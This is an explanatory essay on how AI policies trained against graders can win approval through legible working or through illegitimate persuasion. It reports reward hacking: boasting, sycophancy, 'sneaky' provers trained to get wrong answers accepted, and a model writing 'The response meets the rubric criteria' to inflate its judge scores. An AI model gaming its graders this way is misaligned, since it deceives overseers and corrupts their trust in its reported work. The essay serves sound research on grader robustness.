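# Legibility and Persuasion in Answers Optimized for Graders

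## Answers written to win a grader's approval

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. It first learns to predict text, and its developers then usually train it further on scores. The model writes answers, a *grader* scores each one, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Graders may be people or language models, and researchers also call a language-model grader a judge. The model that writes the answers is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward.

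A policy can raise its score by being right more often, which is what the developers want. It can also set out its work so that the grader can quickly see whether the answer is correct, which is called *legibility*. Or it can use wording that would get a wrong answer accepted as easily as a right one, which is called *illegitimate persuasion*. The score rises in all three cases, so a developer cannot tell from the score alone why it rose.

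### Where graders come in

Some tasks need no grader, because a program can compare the final number of a maths problem with the known result or run code against a set of tests. Much of what people want from a language model cannot be checked this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give the examples of summarising a long document, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a good answer to a medical question also has to be correct, complete, relevant, safe and well reasoned, and no program can check all of that against a known result.

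Automatic checks don't cover everything that makes an answer good. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that shares its title with the DeepMind paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a coding agent should write code that others can maintain, and that passing the tests doesn't show it has done so. They also give a practical reason to use a model rather than a person as the grader. One attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and nobody can read that much fast enough to keep a training run going. According to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), feedback from people or AI systems is still the main way to train models where no one can check quality directly.

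### From a score to a better-scoring model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give the preferred response a higher score. The policy, which is the model being trained, then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards responses that score well.

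Reward models usually rest on the assumption that a person prefers response A to response B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the score. Under this assumption, if A scores one point higher than B, about 73 people in 100 would pick A. Training also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting model. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the objective as the average reward minus β times that drift, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

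Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces human graders with a language model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. The language model can pick the better response in each pair to train a reward model, or its own score can be used directly as the reward. Kenton and colleagues use the direct method, in which their judge evaluates each answer eight times and the reward is the share of favourable verdicts. For open-ended questions, many developers add a rubric, a list of weighted criteria specific to the question. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of the desirable ones.

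One widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the policy write several answers to the same question and compares each with the rest of its group. If answer i receives reward r_i, its *advantage* is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An answer therefore becomes more likely if it scores better than the answers it is compared with, whatever the reason for its higher score.

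A grader can also improve results without any change to the policy. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) describes best-of-n selection, in which a system samples several candidate answers, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI applied this to grade-school maths in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained a verifier to estimate whether a solution was right, sampled 100 solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest estimate. When they varied the number of candidates, accuracy rose up to about 400 and then began to fall. They attribute the drop to wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly scores highly, which a large enough search will find and select.

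### Counting a grader's mistakes

To measure how good a grader is, researchers need the *ground truth*, which is the correct result, known independently of the grader's opinion. This is a problem because developers need graders most where ground truth is missing. Researchers usually work around it by experimenting on maths problems with known answers and hiding those answers from the grader. Kenton and colleagues use the known answers only to measure what happened.

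A grader *accepts* an answer if it judges the answer correct or, when the grader gives numerical scores, if it scores the answer above some cut-off. Suppose a policy writes 100 answers, 60 of them correct.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Grader rejects | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, here 48 of 60, or 80 per cent. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, here 12 of 40, or 30 per cent.

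Now suppose the policy changes its writing style. It still gets 60 answers right, but the grader accepts 70 instead of 60. The average score is the same whether the ten extra acceptances went to correct or wrong answers. If they all went to correct answers, the true-positive rate has risen to 97 per cent and the grader is doing a better job. If they all went to wrong answers, the false-positive rate has risen to 55 per cent and the grader is doing a much worse job.

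Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate graders with a panel of three stronger models. They report false-positive and false-negative rates as shares of all judgements, so these rates cannot be compared directly with the 30 per cent above, which is a share of wrong answers only. The rates do show which way graders tend to err. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and common choice, gave credit that the panel refused in 19.8 per cent of judgements and refused credit that the panel gave in only 4.4 per cent. The weakest grader in the comparison, on medical questions, was too generous in 37.1 per cent of judgements and too strict in 1.0 per cent. A policy trained to seek reward has more to gain from a grader's generous errors than from its strict ones.

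### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task better. The standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and may close its eyes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives an exact condition for a robot that chooses which rooms to clean. The proxy, the stand-in reward that the robot receives, can be hacked when it ranks some two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the true reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues connect the problem to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They mention that an authoritative tone and neat formatting can win approval for a language model by themselves. Kenton and colleagues add bragging and sycophancy, which is telling people what they want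 to hear.

The pattern is clear in experiments where the correct answers are known. Kenton and colleagues trained a policy against a weaker judge on competition-style maths, as a baseline for their tests of training by debate. The judge's scores kept rising, while the share of correct final answers peaked at about 73 per cent and then declined. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest this happens because convincing a judge is often easier than solving the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues saw something similar in medicine, where they had no answer key and used their panel of stronger models instead. For rubric criteria on which the policy had just begun to earn credit from GPT-4o-mini, they measured how much of that credit all three panel models rejected. The share rose from 39 per cent early in training to 65 per cent by the end. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The panel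 can also be wrong, so these figures measure disagreement with better graders and reflect error only indirectly.

Not every flaw in a grader ruins training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) claims in its subtitle that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but it describes rubric rewards as strongly dependent on the quality of the verifier. A small experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) helps reconcile the two. Hou damaged an exact checker for grade-school maths in controlled ways, then used each damaged version both to train a small model and to select the best of 32 answers. When 10 per cent of verdicts were flipped at random, selection kept only 57 per cent of its normal gain, but training kept 91 per cent in one run and 106 per cent in another, so the noise did no measurable harm to training.

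Training can tolerate a checker that flips one verdict in ten because it averages over thousands of answers, and a correct answer still earns 0.9 on average while a wrong one earns 0.1. Selection picks a single answer, so the errors don't average out. If 4 of 32 answers to a question are correct, the checker will accept about 3.6 correct answers and 2.8 wrong ones, and its verdicts provide no way to tell them apart.

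Hou's other damaged checker looked only at whether the answer had the required format. With this checker, training kept 30 and 16 per cent of its gain, and selection kept almost none. The error was systematic. The checker favoured the same feature in every answer, so averaging could not remove the error, and the policy learned to produce the format almost every time. Hou's study covers one small model and two runs per setting, and the exact percentages may not hold for larger models. The difference between random and systematic error probably will, since it follows from how the training works. Persuasive writing matters for the same reason, because a grader that favours a confident tone will favour it every time.

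### Four answers about pens

Suppose a policy is asked what 18 pens cost if 3 pens cost 4 pounds. Eighteen pens make six groups of three, so the correct answer is 24 pounds. Here are four answers the policy might write.

| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Bare 24 | "24." |
| Worked 24 | "18 pens make 6 groups of 3. Each group costs £4. 6 × 4 = 24, so the pens cost £24." |
| Boastful 54 | "The pens cost £54. This result is rigorous, and I have verified it carefully by two independent methods." |
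| Worked 54 | "Each pen costs £3. There are 18 pens. 18 × 3 = 54, so the pens cost £54." |

Imagine a grader who has ten seconds and does not know the answer. Which features of these texts are any help?

A grader can judge the bare 24 only by solving the problem from scratch, which is easy with pens and hopeless with a long proof. The worked 24 makes a few short claims that the grader can check against the question. The boast in the third answer doesn't mention pens and could be pasted under "24" unchanged. The worked 54 is the troublesome one. Its mistake is visible in the first line, and a grader who looks back at the price will catch it, but a grader who checks only the multiplication will find that 18 × 3 is 54 and accept the answer.

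Suppose the grader accepts every answer that offers some support and rejects the bare 24. The true-positive rate is 50 per cent and the false-positive rate is 100 per cent. Under the group formula above, the bare 24 gets an advantage of −1.73 and each of the other three answers gets +0.58. Training will make both wrong answers more likely and one of the right answers less likely. Best-of-four selection can do no better than pick at random among the three accepted answers, two of which are wrong.

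In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked a model for a derivation in statistical physics. The excerpt they quote from its answer describes a derivation without giving one and includes the sentence "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave the answer the maximum score of 1.000, but gave 0.648 to another model that wrote out a central formula. A keyword search found language like that quoted sentence in 75.2 per cent of the first model's responses. When the researchers had the same judge regrade those responses with instructions to give no credit for such claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Some of this large drop may have occurred because the judge became stricter in general. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports showing the judge only the model's final output, so that self-praise in the reasoning cannot affect the score.

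OpenAI's post *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) has an example similar to the worked 54. OpenAI rewarded a model for wrong answers that a weaker model would accept. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early attempt gave 5 times 9 as 36, which anyone who checks the sums will notice. A later one restated the ages correctly, then multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and arrived at 75, with every multiplication correct. People with limited time also made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from a model that OpenAI had optimized only for correctness as when judging less optimized ones. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in the paper behind the post, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, describe those solutions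 as lacking reasoning that is clear and easy to check.

Steps can help a grader recognize a right answer, but they can also mislead the grader into accepting a wrong one. A boast gives no evidence either way. Anyone who knows that the pens cost 24 pounds can immediately tell help from rhetoric in the four answers, but the grader has only the text and ten seconds. For a medical summary or open-ended research, there may be nobody who knows the right answer.

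## What makes an answer legible

An answer is legible if a grader with little time and no answer key can still judge it correctly. Kirchner and colleagues compare legible answers to written court opinions, which give the reasons for a decision so that others can examine them. Their informal test is whether a reader can understand an explanation well enough to spot any error in it. To make the test measurable, they split it into two conditions, completeness and soundness.

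### Completeness and soundness

Both conditions concern a *prover*, the model that gives an answer and justifies it, and a *verifier*, the weaker model that checks the answer and its justification. *Completeness* means that the prover produces correct answers and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects wrong answers, including those written to fool it.

In the paper's notation, x is a problem from the set X, and π(x) is the solution that the prover π writes for it. The verifier's score v(x, z) for a solution z runs from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). The indicator 1_correct(x, z) equals 1 if the final answer in z matches the known answer, and 0 otherwise. Completeness requires that, for every x in X,

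1_correct(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1.

Soundness requires that, for every x in X and every prover π′ in the family H,

if 1_correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

H contains all provers of the same model family as π, including "sneaky" ones that try to get wrong answers accepted.

A verifier is useful only if it both accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. It could meet the first condition by accepting everything, or the second, called soundness, by rejecting everything.

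Completeness also depends on both the policy's pass rate and the grader's true-positive rate, which were 60 per cent and 80 per cent in the earlier example of 100 answers. A policy that is bad at maths fails the completeness condition even if the grader recognizes every correct answer it writes, so the true-positive rate is the better guide to how legible its correct answers are.

No person or neural network meets these conditions perfectly, and Kirchner and colleagues use relaxed versions in practice. The prover should have a high pass rate, and the verifier should have a high true-positive rate on the prover's solutions and a low false-positive rate on wrong solutions that an adversary has found with limited training. They set no threshold for "high" or "low", so legibility is a matter of degree. Measured legibility also depends on how hard somebody has tried to fool the verifier. The 30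 per cent false-positive rate in the earlier example came from ordinary mistakes, and a policy aimed at deceiving the same grader could well raise it.

### Proof as a conversation

The two conditions come from theoretical computer science. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) say that an efficient way of proving theorems should make it possible to prove a true theorem and impossible to prove a false one, and that checking the proof should be quick however long it took to find. A written proof can do all this, but they wanted something more general, so they let the verifier toss coins and question the prover.

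One of their examples concerns square numbers. When the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 are divided by 7, the remainders are always 1, 2 or 4. Suppose a prover claims that 3 is not a "square", meaning that it is not one of these remainders. The verifier secretly picks a number, say 2, squares it to get 4, and tosses a coin. On heads, it sends the prover 4. On tails, it multiplies 4 by 3 to get 12, divides by 7, and sends the remainder, 5. The prover must say which way the coin fell. An honest prover can always tell, because 4 is on the list of squares and 5 is not.

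If the prover makes the same claim about 2, the claim is false, because 2 is a square. On tails the verifier multiplies 4 by 2 and sends the remainder of 8, which is 1 and also on the list of squares. Whatever number the verifier picks, it sends a square on both heads and tails, so the prover can only guess how the coin landed. A false claim survives twenty rounds about once in a million attempts. Anybody can list the squares for 7, but the conversation becomes useful for very large numbers that are hard to factor, because nobody knows a fast general method for identifying squares there.

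The formal definition allows a small chance of error. For an input of length n, the verifier must accept a true statement with probability at least 1 − n^(−k) and a false one with probability at most n^(−k), for any constant k once n is large enough. The second condition must hold against every possible prover, even one with unlimited computing power, so it relies only on the randomness of the verifier's own coin flips. The verifier's running time may grow at most polynomially in n.

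Babai independently devised a similar system. Babai and Moran (1988) describe it as a game in which King Arthur recognizes the wizard Merlin's superior intellect but does not trust him. Arthur, the verifier, tosses his coins in public, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier keep the tosses secret. Babai and Moran call a proof "a process of convincing a distrustful party" and suggest that the verifier may matter more than the prover. Babai, Fortnow and Lund date both systems to 1985 and note the later discovery that every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time, has an interactive proof.

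In all this work, a person designs the verifier's rule. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked whether two neural networks could learn such a rule. Their verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while their prover always argues for "yes". They restate completeness as the possibility of perfect recall, meaning some prover can help the verifier find every true "yes". They restate soundness as guaranteed perfect precision, meaning no prover can trick the verifier into a false "yes".

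In one task, a verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. Such a message is legible because the verifier can check one place instead of searching the whole image.

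Anil and colleagues also showed that the order of play matters. If the prover commits to a strategy first, the verifier can adapt to it and use any informative message against a prover who is arguing for a false "yes", so the prover does best by sending nothing informative. If the verifier sees the particular problem before choosing its rule, it can choose "always give the right answer to this one" and learn nothing about checking. Simultaneous play allows good outcomes, but it also allows one in which the verifier always ignores the prover. Of the eight orderings they compared, only the two in which the verifier chooses its rule first, before seeing the problem, guarantee that every equilibrium is complete and sound. An equilibrium is a state in which neither player gains by changing strategy. Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar result for their own version, assuming that the prover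 can be any function from problems to solutions. Real language models don't satisfy that assumption, so the theorem supports the design but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

### The grader, the writers and the time

Whether an answer is legible depends on who is checking it, who might be trying to deceive the checker, and how long the checker has.

Graders differ in what they know. OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), a post about attempts at ten research-level maths problems, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. A proof that a specialist can check in an afternoon may be beyond other mathematicians. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words, whoever the grader is. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of faces, which people recognize easily without being able to explain how they know whose face it is.

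Soundness is a claim about every writer in a class, so it depends on which writers the class includes. Goldwasser and colleagues require soundness against any prover. Kirchner and colleagues require it only against provers of the same family, because they want to know whether one can trust answers from a given kind of model, and their experiments test a limited set of attacks. The choice of class can completely change whether a verifier counts as sound. Anil and colleagues found that verifiers trained alongside fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive. A cooperative prover's messages are always true, so training does not push the verifier to check them, and its answers will look excellent until it receives messages from a less cooperative prover.

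Time limits can be abstract, like the polynomial bound in the theory, or concrete. Kirchner and colleagues gave their human judges 45 seconds per solution and no scratch paper, calculator or internet access. They call the resulting accuracy only one of many ways to measure legibility to people. With another minute, some judges would presumably have caught errors they missed.

### Readable, explained, faithful, plausible

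An answer is *readable* if a reader can follow the text without effort. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) reviews earlier definitions and shows that several researchers have used "legibility" for something close to this. One group uses an AI judge to estimate whether a person can read and follow a model's reasoning. Another study uses an AI judge to look for meaningless text. Readability helps a grader, but the boastful 54 is as readable as an answer can be and contains nothing to check.

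*Explainability* concerns how the model arrived at its answer, while legibility concerns only whether the solution is right. Kirchner and colleagues say that an explanation accounts for the model's reasoning, correct or not, and can be arbitrarily complex. A perfect account of the computation inside a network might run to thousands of pages without helping the grader work out the price of 18 pens.

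A model's stated reasoning is *faithful* if it is the reasoning the model really used. Suppose a model remembered the answer 24 from a nearly identical problem and then wrote out steps leading to it. A grader could check those steps just as well, even though the model didn't use them to get the answer. Kirchner and colleagues suggest having one model reason in whatever way gives the most accurate answers and a second turn that reasoning into a justification for people to check. They think this may be better than training the original reasoning to be legible, because such training could reduce accuracy and might encourage a model to hide its intentions. Learning about a model's intentions requires faithful reasoning, which a legible proof does not provide.

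*Plausibility* is the easiest of the four to confuse with legibility, because both lead a grader to accept correct answers. But plausibility also makes a wrong answer look right, as the worked 54 does to a hurried reader, whereas legibility helps the reader find the mistake. Roytburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning models optimized for coherence over validity. If that is common, a grader who rewards coherent reasoning will often reward invalid reasoning.

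### Whether a weaker model can finish the argument

Roytburg and colleagues propose a different way to measure legibility. They take part of a *reasoning trace*, the intermediate text a reasoning model writes before its final answer, starting from the beginning. They give this part to a much weaker model and see whether that model can finish the problem. If the trace sets out the essential steps, the weaker model should do better as it sees more of them.

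They collected 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models on competition maths, law-school logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. Two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, did the continuing. The main score, *first-order transfer utility*, is the weaker models' average accuracy across all the cut-off points:

FOTU = (1/N) × Σ μ(x),

where μ(x) is their accuracy after seeing the first x per cent of a trace and N is the number of cut-off points. For example, accuracies of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent at four points give a score of 69. A trace that keeps its key step to the end might give 10, 10, 20 and 95, for a score of 34. A second score measures how evenly the weaker models' first correct answers are spread over the trace. It is low if a trace gives everything away in one place.

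More accurate models tended to rank lower on transfer, with a rank correlation of −0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1. The abstract reports that the highest-performing and the most efficient models rank lowest, but there were exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model at 81 per cent, came eleventh of twelve on the main score, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, third and fourth in accuracy at about 70 per cent, came first and third. Longer traces also tended to score better, with a correlation of 0.68, but length doesn't fully explain the ranking, which stayed similar (0.73) when the researchers adjusted for it. The ranking also stayed broadly similar when they used only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared, so the weaker models were not just copying the answer.

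For a grader, it matters more whether transfer predicts how well a weak model can *check* a trace. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues asked small models to judge complete traces, some of them wrong. The table shows how strongly a model's transfer score correlated with precision, the share of flagged traces that were wrong, for Phi-3-Mini on traces with planted errors.

| Task | Correlation with precision | After adjusting for length |
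|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Graduate science | 0.77 | −0.09 |

On maths, transfer was also associated with catching a larger share of the errors. On logic puzzles, it was associated with fewer false alarms but not with finding more mistakes. On science, the relationship disappeared after controlling for length, which the researchers attribute to missing knowledge. A small model can redo a line of algebra, but it can't derive a chemistry fact it never learned. With only about a dozen models behind each correlation and no human judges, these results are suggestive at best, but they support the idea that written-out reasoning is easier to check when the grader can redo the steps.

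Transfer is incomplete as a definition of legibility, though, because it leaves out soundness. The scores come only from problems that all 12 models solved, so they measure how useful correct traces are and don't cover deceptive ones. A weak model given the first line of the worked solution that reaches 54, "Each pen costs £3", will probably continue to 54. A style of writing that makes a right argument easy to continue can do the same for a wrong one. Transfer is better understood as an indicator of completeness that takes few resources to measure, useful where nobody has the means to train an adversary. Existing training methods don't seem to encourage transfer. Among correct answers, the scores from three reward models had almost no relation to it.

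### A proof that teaches nothing

In the squares example, the verifier already knows how each coin fell, so correct replies from an honest prover convince it of the claim but give it no other information. Goldwasser and colleagues call a proof *zero-knowledge* if this holds even for a verifier that cheats. Their squares protocol may fail that test, because a cheating verifier could send the number 42 instead of a number it had prepared and learn from the reply whether 42 is a square, which it might not have been able to work out alone. They give a more elaborate protocol that prevents this.

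*How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) describes how a prover can give strong evidence that a theorem is true and that they know a proof, without revealing any other information about the proof. The main theorem of *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson) is that, if secure encryption exists, such proofs are possible for every problem in NP, the class in which a computer can quickly check a written proof of a "yes" answer.

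Such a proof is legible by the definition above, because the verifier accepts true claims and a dishonest prover almost never gets a false one accepted. The definition covers only whether the grader reaches the right verdict, which may seem odd for a word that suggests reading and understanding. A teacher, or a mathematician hoping to use the method elsewhere, would want more from a solution than a correct verdict.

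Written answers face a further restriction. A later reader who finds the record of the squares protocol has no reason to believe it, because anyone who knew the coin tosses in advance could have written out a convincing conversation without being able to prove anything. Babai and Moran point out that ordinary proofs can convince later generations, while interactive ones present difficulties for third parties. They suggest that an agreed public source of random numbers could sometimes replace the verifier's coins. Without such a source, the conversation is legible only to the verifier who took part.

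### A proof that only a machine can follow

Mathematicians had proofs that were hard to check long before language models. Babai and Moran mention the Four Color Theorem, whose proof relies on extensive computer calculation, and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills over 5,000 pages scattered across a century of papers. They thought a proof that long very likely contained an oversight, and that it was hard to tell whether the oversight was significant.

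Formal proof software can settle such questions. An author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks that every step follows from the previous ones. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published before October 2026, includes a Lean proof for each of its ten research results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a far larger collection from an unreleased model, with only some of the proofs in Lean. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the collection contains 372 families of related results and that OpenAI warned the unformalized ones could contain problems.

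According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen more. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. Lean immediately catches a sign error that breaks a proof, while a human referee can miss it.

The legibility of these manuscripts depends on the grader. A formal proof is almost perfectly legible to Lean, however long and strange it is, but a mathematician reading the same file unaided may be unable to judge it at all. The two do much better together, because Lean can check the steps while the mathematician reads only the definitions and the statement of the theorem. Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement expresses the theorem the manuscript claims. A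 writer who wanted to deceive would do best to create a mismatch between the two, for instance by defining a familiar term in a way that makes the theorem trivial.

For results without a Lean version, readers have only the prose. People edited the write-up of one result, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it easier to read. The editing may save a referee time, but it doesn't by itself make mistakes easier to find.

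Mathematicians also want to understand the proofs they accept. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted did not endorse the proofs. The group holds that machine-produced arguments do not remove the need for human understanding and collective checking. Collective checking requires legibility, but human understanding requires something more, which a complete set of Lean proofs would not provide.

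### A right answer by wrong steps

A fifth answer to the pen problem might be: "Only 18 − 12 = 6 of the pens need paying for. Each costs £4. 6 × 4 = 24, so the pens cost £24." The total is correct, but the argument is nonsense. Should a legible answer of this kind lead the grader to accept or reject it?

Kirchner and colleagues treat this solution one way in their notation and another in their instructions to human judges. The indicator 1_correct depends only on the final answer, so a verifier that rejects the solution has made a mistake. But they asked the judges to evaluate the whole solution, and a judge who followed the instructions would reject it. The sample task in their appendix includes a milder case, in which a solution about the weights of animals reaches the correct total of 260 pounds but says along the way that a pink frog "is a green toad", when the problem says only that they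 weigh the same. They told judges to be lenient about language and strict about mathematics, but it isn't obvious in the 45 seconds allowed which kind of error this is.

The choice of standard can noticeably change the measured error rates. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 60 had the right final answer, and the grader rejected 12 of those 60. If a correct answer must also have valid steps, and 6 of the 12 did not, then those 6 rejections were right. The true-positive rate rises from 80 to 89 per cent and the false-positive rate falls from 30 to 26 per cent, although the grader's verdicts are the same.

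Neither standard suits every purpose. Someone buying pens needs only the total, and the final answer is also much easier to check automatically, which is why so many experiments rely on it. The final answer is a poor standard when people will reuse the steps, as they do with code, medical reasoning, and proofs, where a broken argument leaves even a true theorem unproved.

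## What makes persuasion illegitimate

A worked solution and a boast both persuade a grader. Most people would object only to the boast, but their reasons might differ. They might object that the writer meant to mislead, that the boast influences the grader without engaging the grader's reasoning, that it would stop working if the grader knew why it was there, or that it would work just as well in a wrong answer. Each reason can serve as a criterion for judging other features of an answer, and the four criteria often lead to different judgments.

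### What the writer meant to do

Philosophers discuss illegitimate influence mostly under the name of manipulation, which they usually distinguish from both coercion and rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) begins with Irving, who has tried and failed to change Tonya's plans by giving her reasons. He might instead exaggerate the benefits of what he wants, make her feel guilty or nag her. On many accounts, these tactics are manipulative because of what Irving intends. Claudia Mills holds that a manipulator knowingly disguises bad reasons as good ones. Robert Noggle holds that a manipulator tries to make somebody's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the relevant ideal, for example by giving them a false belief. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, stresses that Noggle defines manipulative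 acts by what the agent intends. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this "trickery" view the most influential account, but criticizes it.

People blame a liar more than someone who is honestly mistaken because the liar intends to deceive. Intent is less useful to a grader, who may receive the same false statement from both and is equally likely to accept it. Judging by intent can also mean condemning a harmless answer. If a student hopes to trick an examiner but accidentally writes a valid proof, the examiner still has a good reason to accept it.

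Trained models fit this criterion especially badly. In the pen example, training would reinforce the boastful 54 just as strongly if the policy had produced the boast by chance. After many such updates, the policy may boast regularly, even though no developer asked for boasts and training never required it to plan a deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar algorithm that tries versions of a digital platform and keeps whichever gets more people to buy a product or vote for a candidate. The algorithm could easily settle on a design that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen it deliberately.

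To handle such cases, philosophers have proposed dropping the requirement of intent, denying that algorithms manipulate, or saying that they manipulate only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation by a kind of carelessness, in which the influencer disregards whether a method reveals reasons to the target. On his view, a developer who rewards approval and never checks whether the approved answers are right might be at fault. But applying this view still requires a way to tell which methods reveal reasons, and the writer's state of mind doesn't provide one.

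Some models may have something close to an intention. Deception was at least the training goal for Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky provers. But a grader cannot infer a policy's intentions from its answer, and the policy's stated reasoning may not be faithful.

### Getting around the grader's reasoning

Another common view is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as well as people imagine. But the Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this is too strict a test, since none of Irving's tactics completely bypasses Tonya's deliberation.

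Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more broadly, as hidden influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their definition covers framing effects. For example, there is evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent fatality rate. The definition has trouble with nagging, which the target easily notices. An even broader definition could count every non-rational influence as manipulation, but it would include wearing smart clothes to a job interview.

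The worked 54 causes a different problem, because it relies on the grader's own multiplication. A grader who couldn't multiply might have been harder to fool. Moti Gorin's account allows for this, since he describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, which can happen even while the target reasons well. Massimo Renzo goes further, saying that manipulators exploit the target's capacity to respond to reasons. Both accounts still include intention, but failing to track reasons is close to what worries a developer. For a maths problem, the relevant reasons are whatever bears on whether the answer is correct.

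Influence that bypasses reasoning can also be harmless. A grader who trusts a reliable calculator doesn't reason about the sum but still reaches the right verdict.

### Telling the grader why the feature is there

Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, says influence is manipulative if a chain of events has its effect "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Researchers could test for this by telling a grader that the policy adds a certain feature because it raises scores, then checking whether the feature still raises them. A grader who learns that the policy shows its working because graders like to see it can still check that 6 × 4 is 24. But a claim to have verified the answer by two methods no longer persuades a grader who learns that the policy adds this claim to everything it writes.

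Wang, Shi and colleagues came close to this experiment when they told their judge to ignore claims that an answer met the rubric, and scores fell sharply. But the result of such a test depends on the grader's self-control as well as on the feature, which makes it a poor way to define illegitimate persuasion. Patients who know all about framing effects may still feel better about a 90 per cent survival rate than a 10 per cent death rate. If a grader keeps rewarding a confident tone after a warning, this criterion would class the tone as legitimate, even though its persistence makes it more dangerous. Warnings are still worth trying as a remedy, though they can also make a grader overcorrect and ignore a citation that supports the answer.

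### The swap test

The remaining criterion comes from an argument about politics. Nathan Robinson argues in *"Debate" Versus Persuasion* (Current Affairs, 2017) that debate is a contest of persuasion and that rhetoric doesn't deserve its bad reputation. Scott Alexander replies in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017) that rhetoric works for anyone who uses it well, and he says the same of documentaries, which another writer had recommended for spreading scientific facts. A health institute can make a moving film about a smoker who got lung cancer, but a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man who got cancer from asbestos and was saved by research the tobacco industry funded.

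Alexander calls such tools *symmetric weapons*. Logical debate is an *asymmetric weapon*, because under good conditions it helps people more when they are right. He says people who rely on symmetric weapons can win only by coincidence.

For a grader, the two sides are correct and wrong answers. The *swap test* asks whether a feature that helps a correct answer would help a wrong answer just as much. Let ΔT be the change in the true-positive rate when the policy adds the feature, and ΔF the change in the false-positive rate. The feature is illegitimate persuasion if

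ΔF > 0 and ΔF ≥ ΔT.

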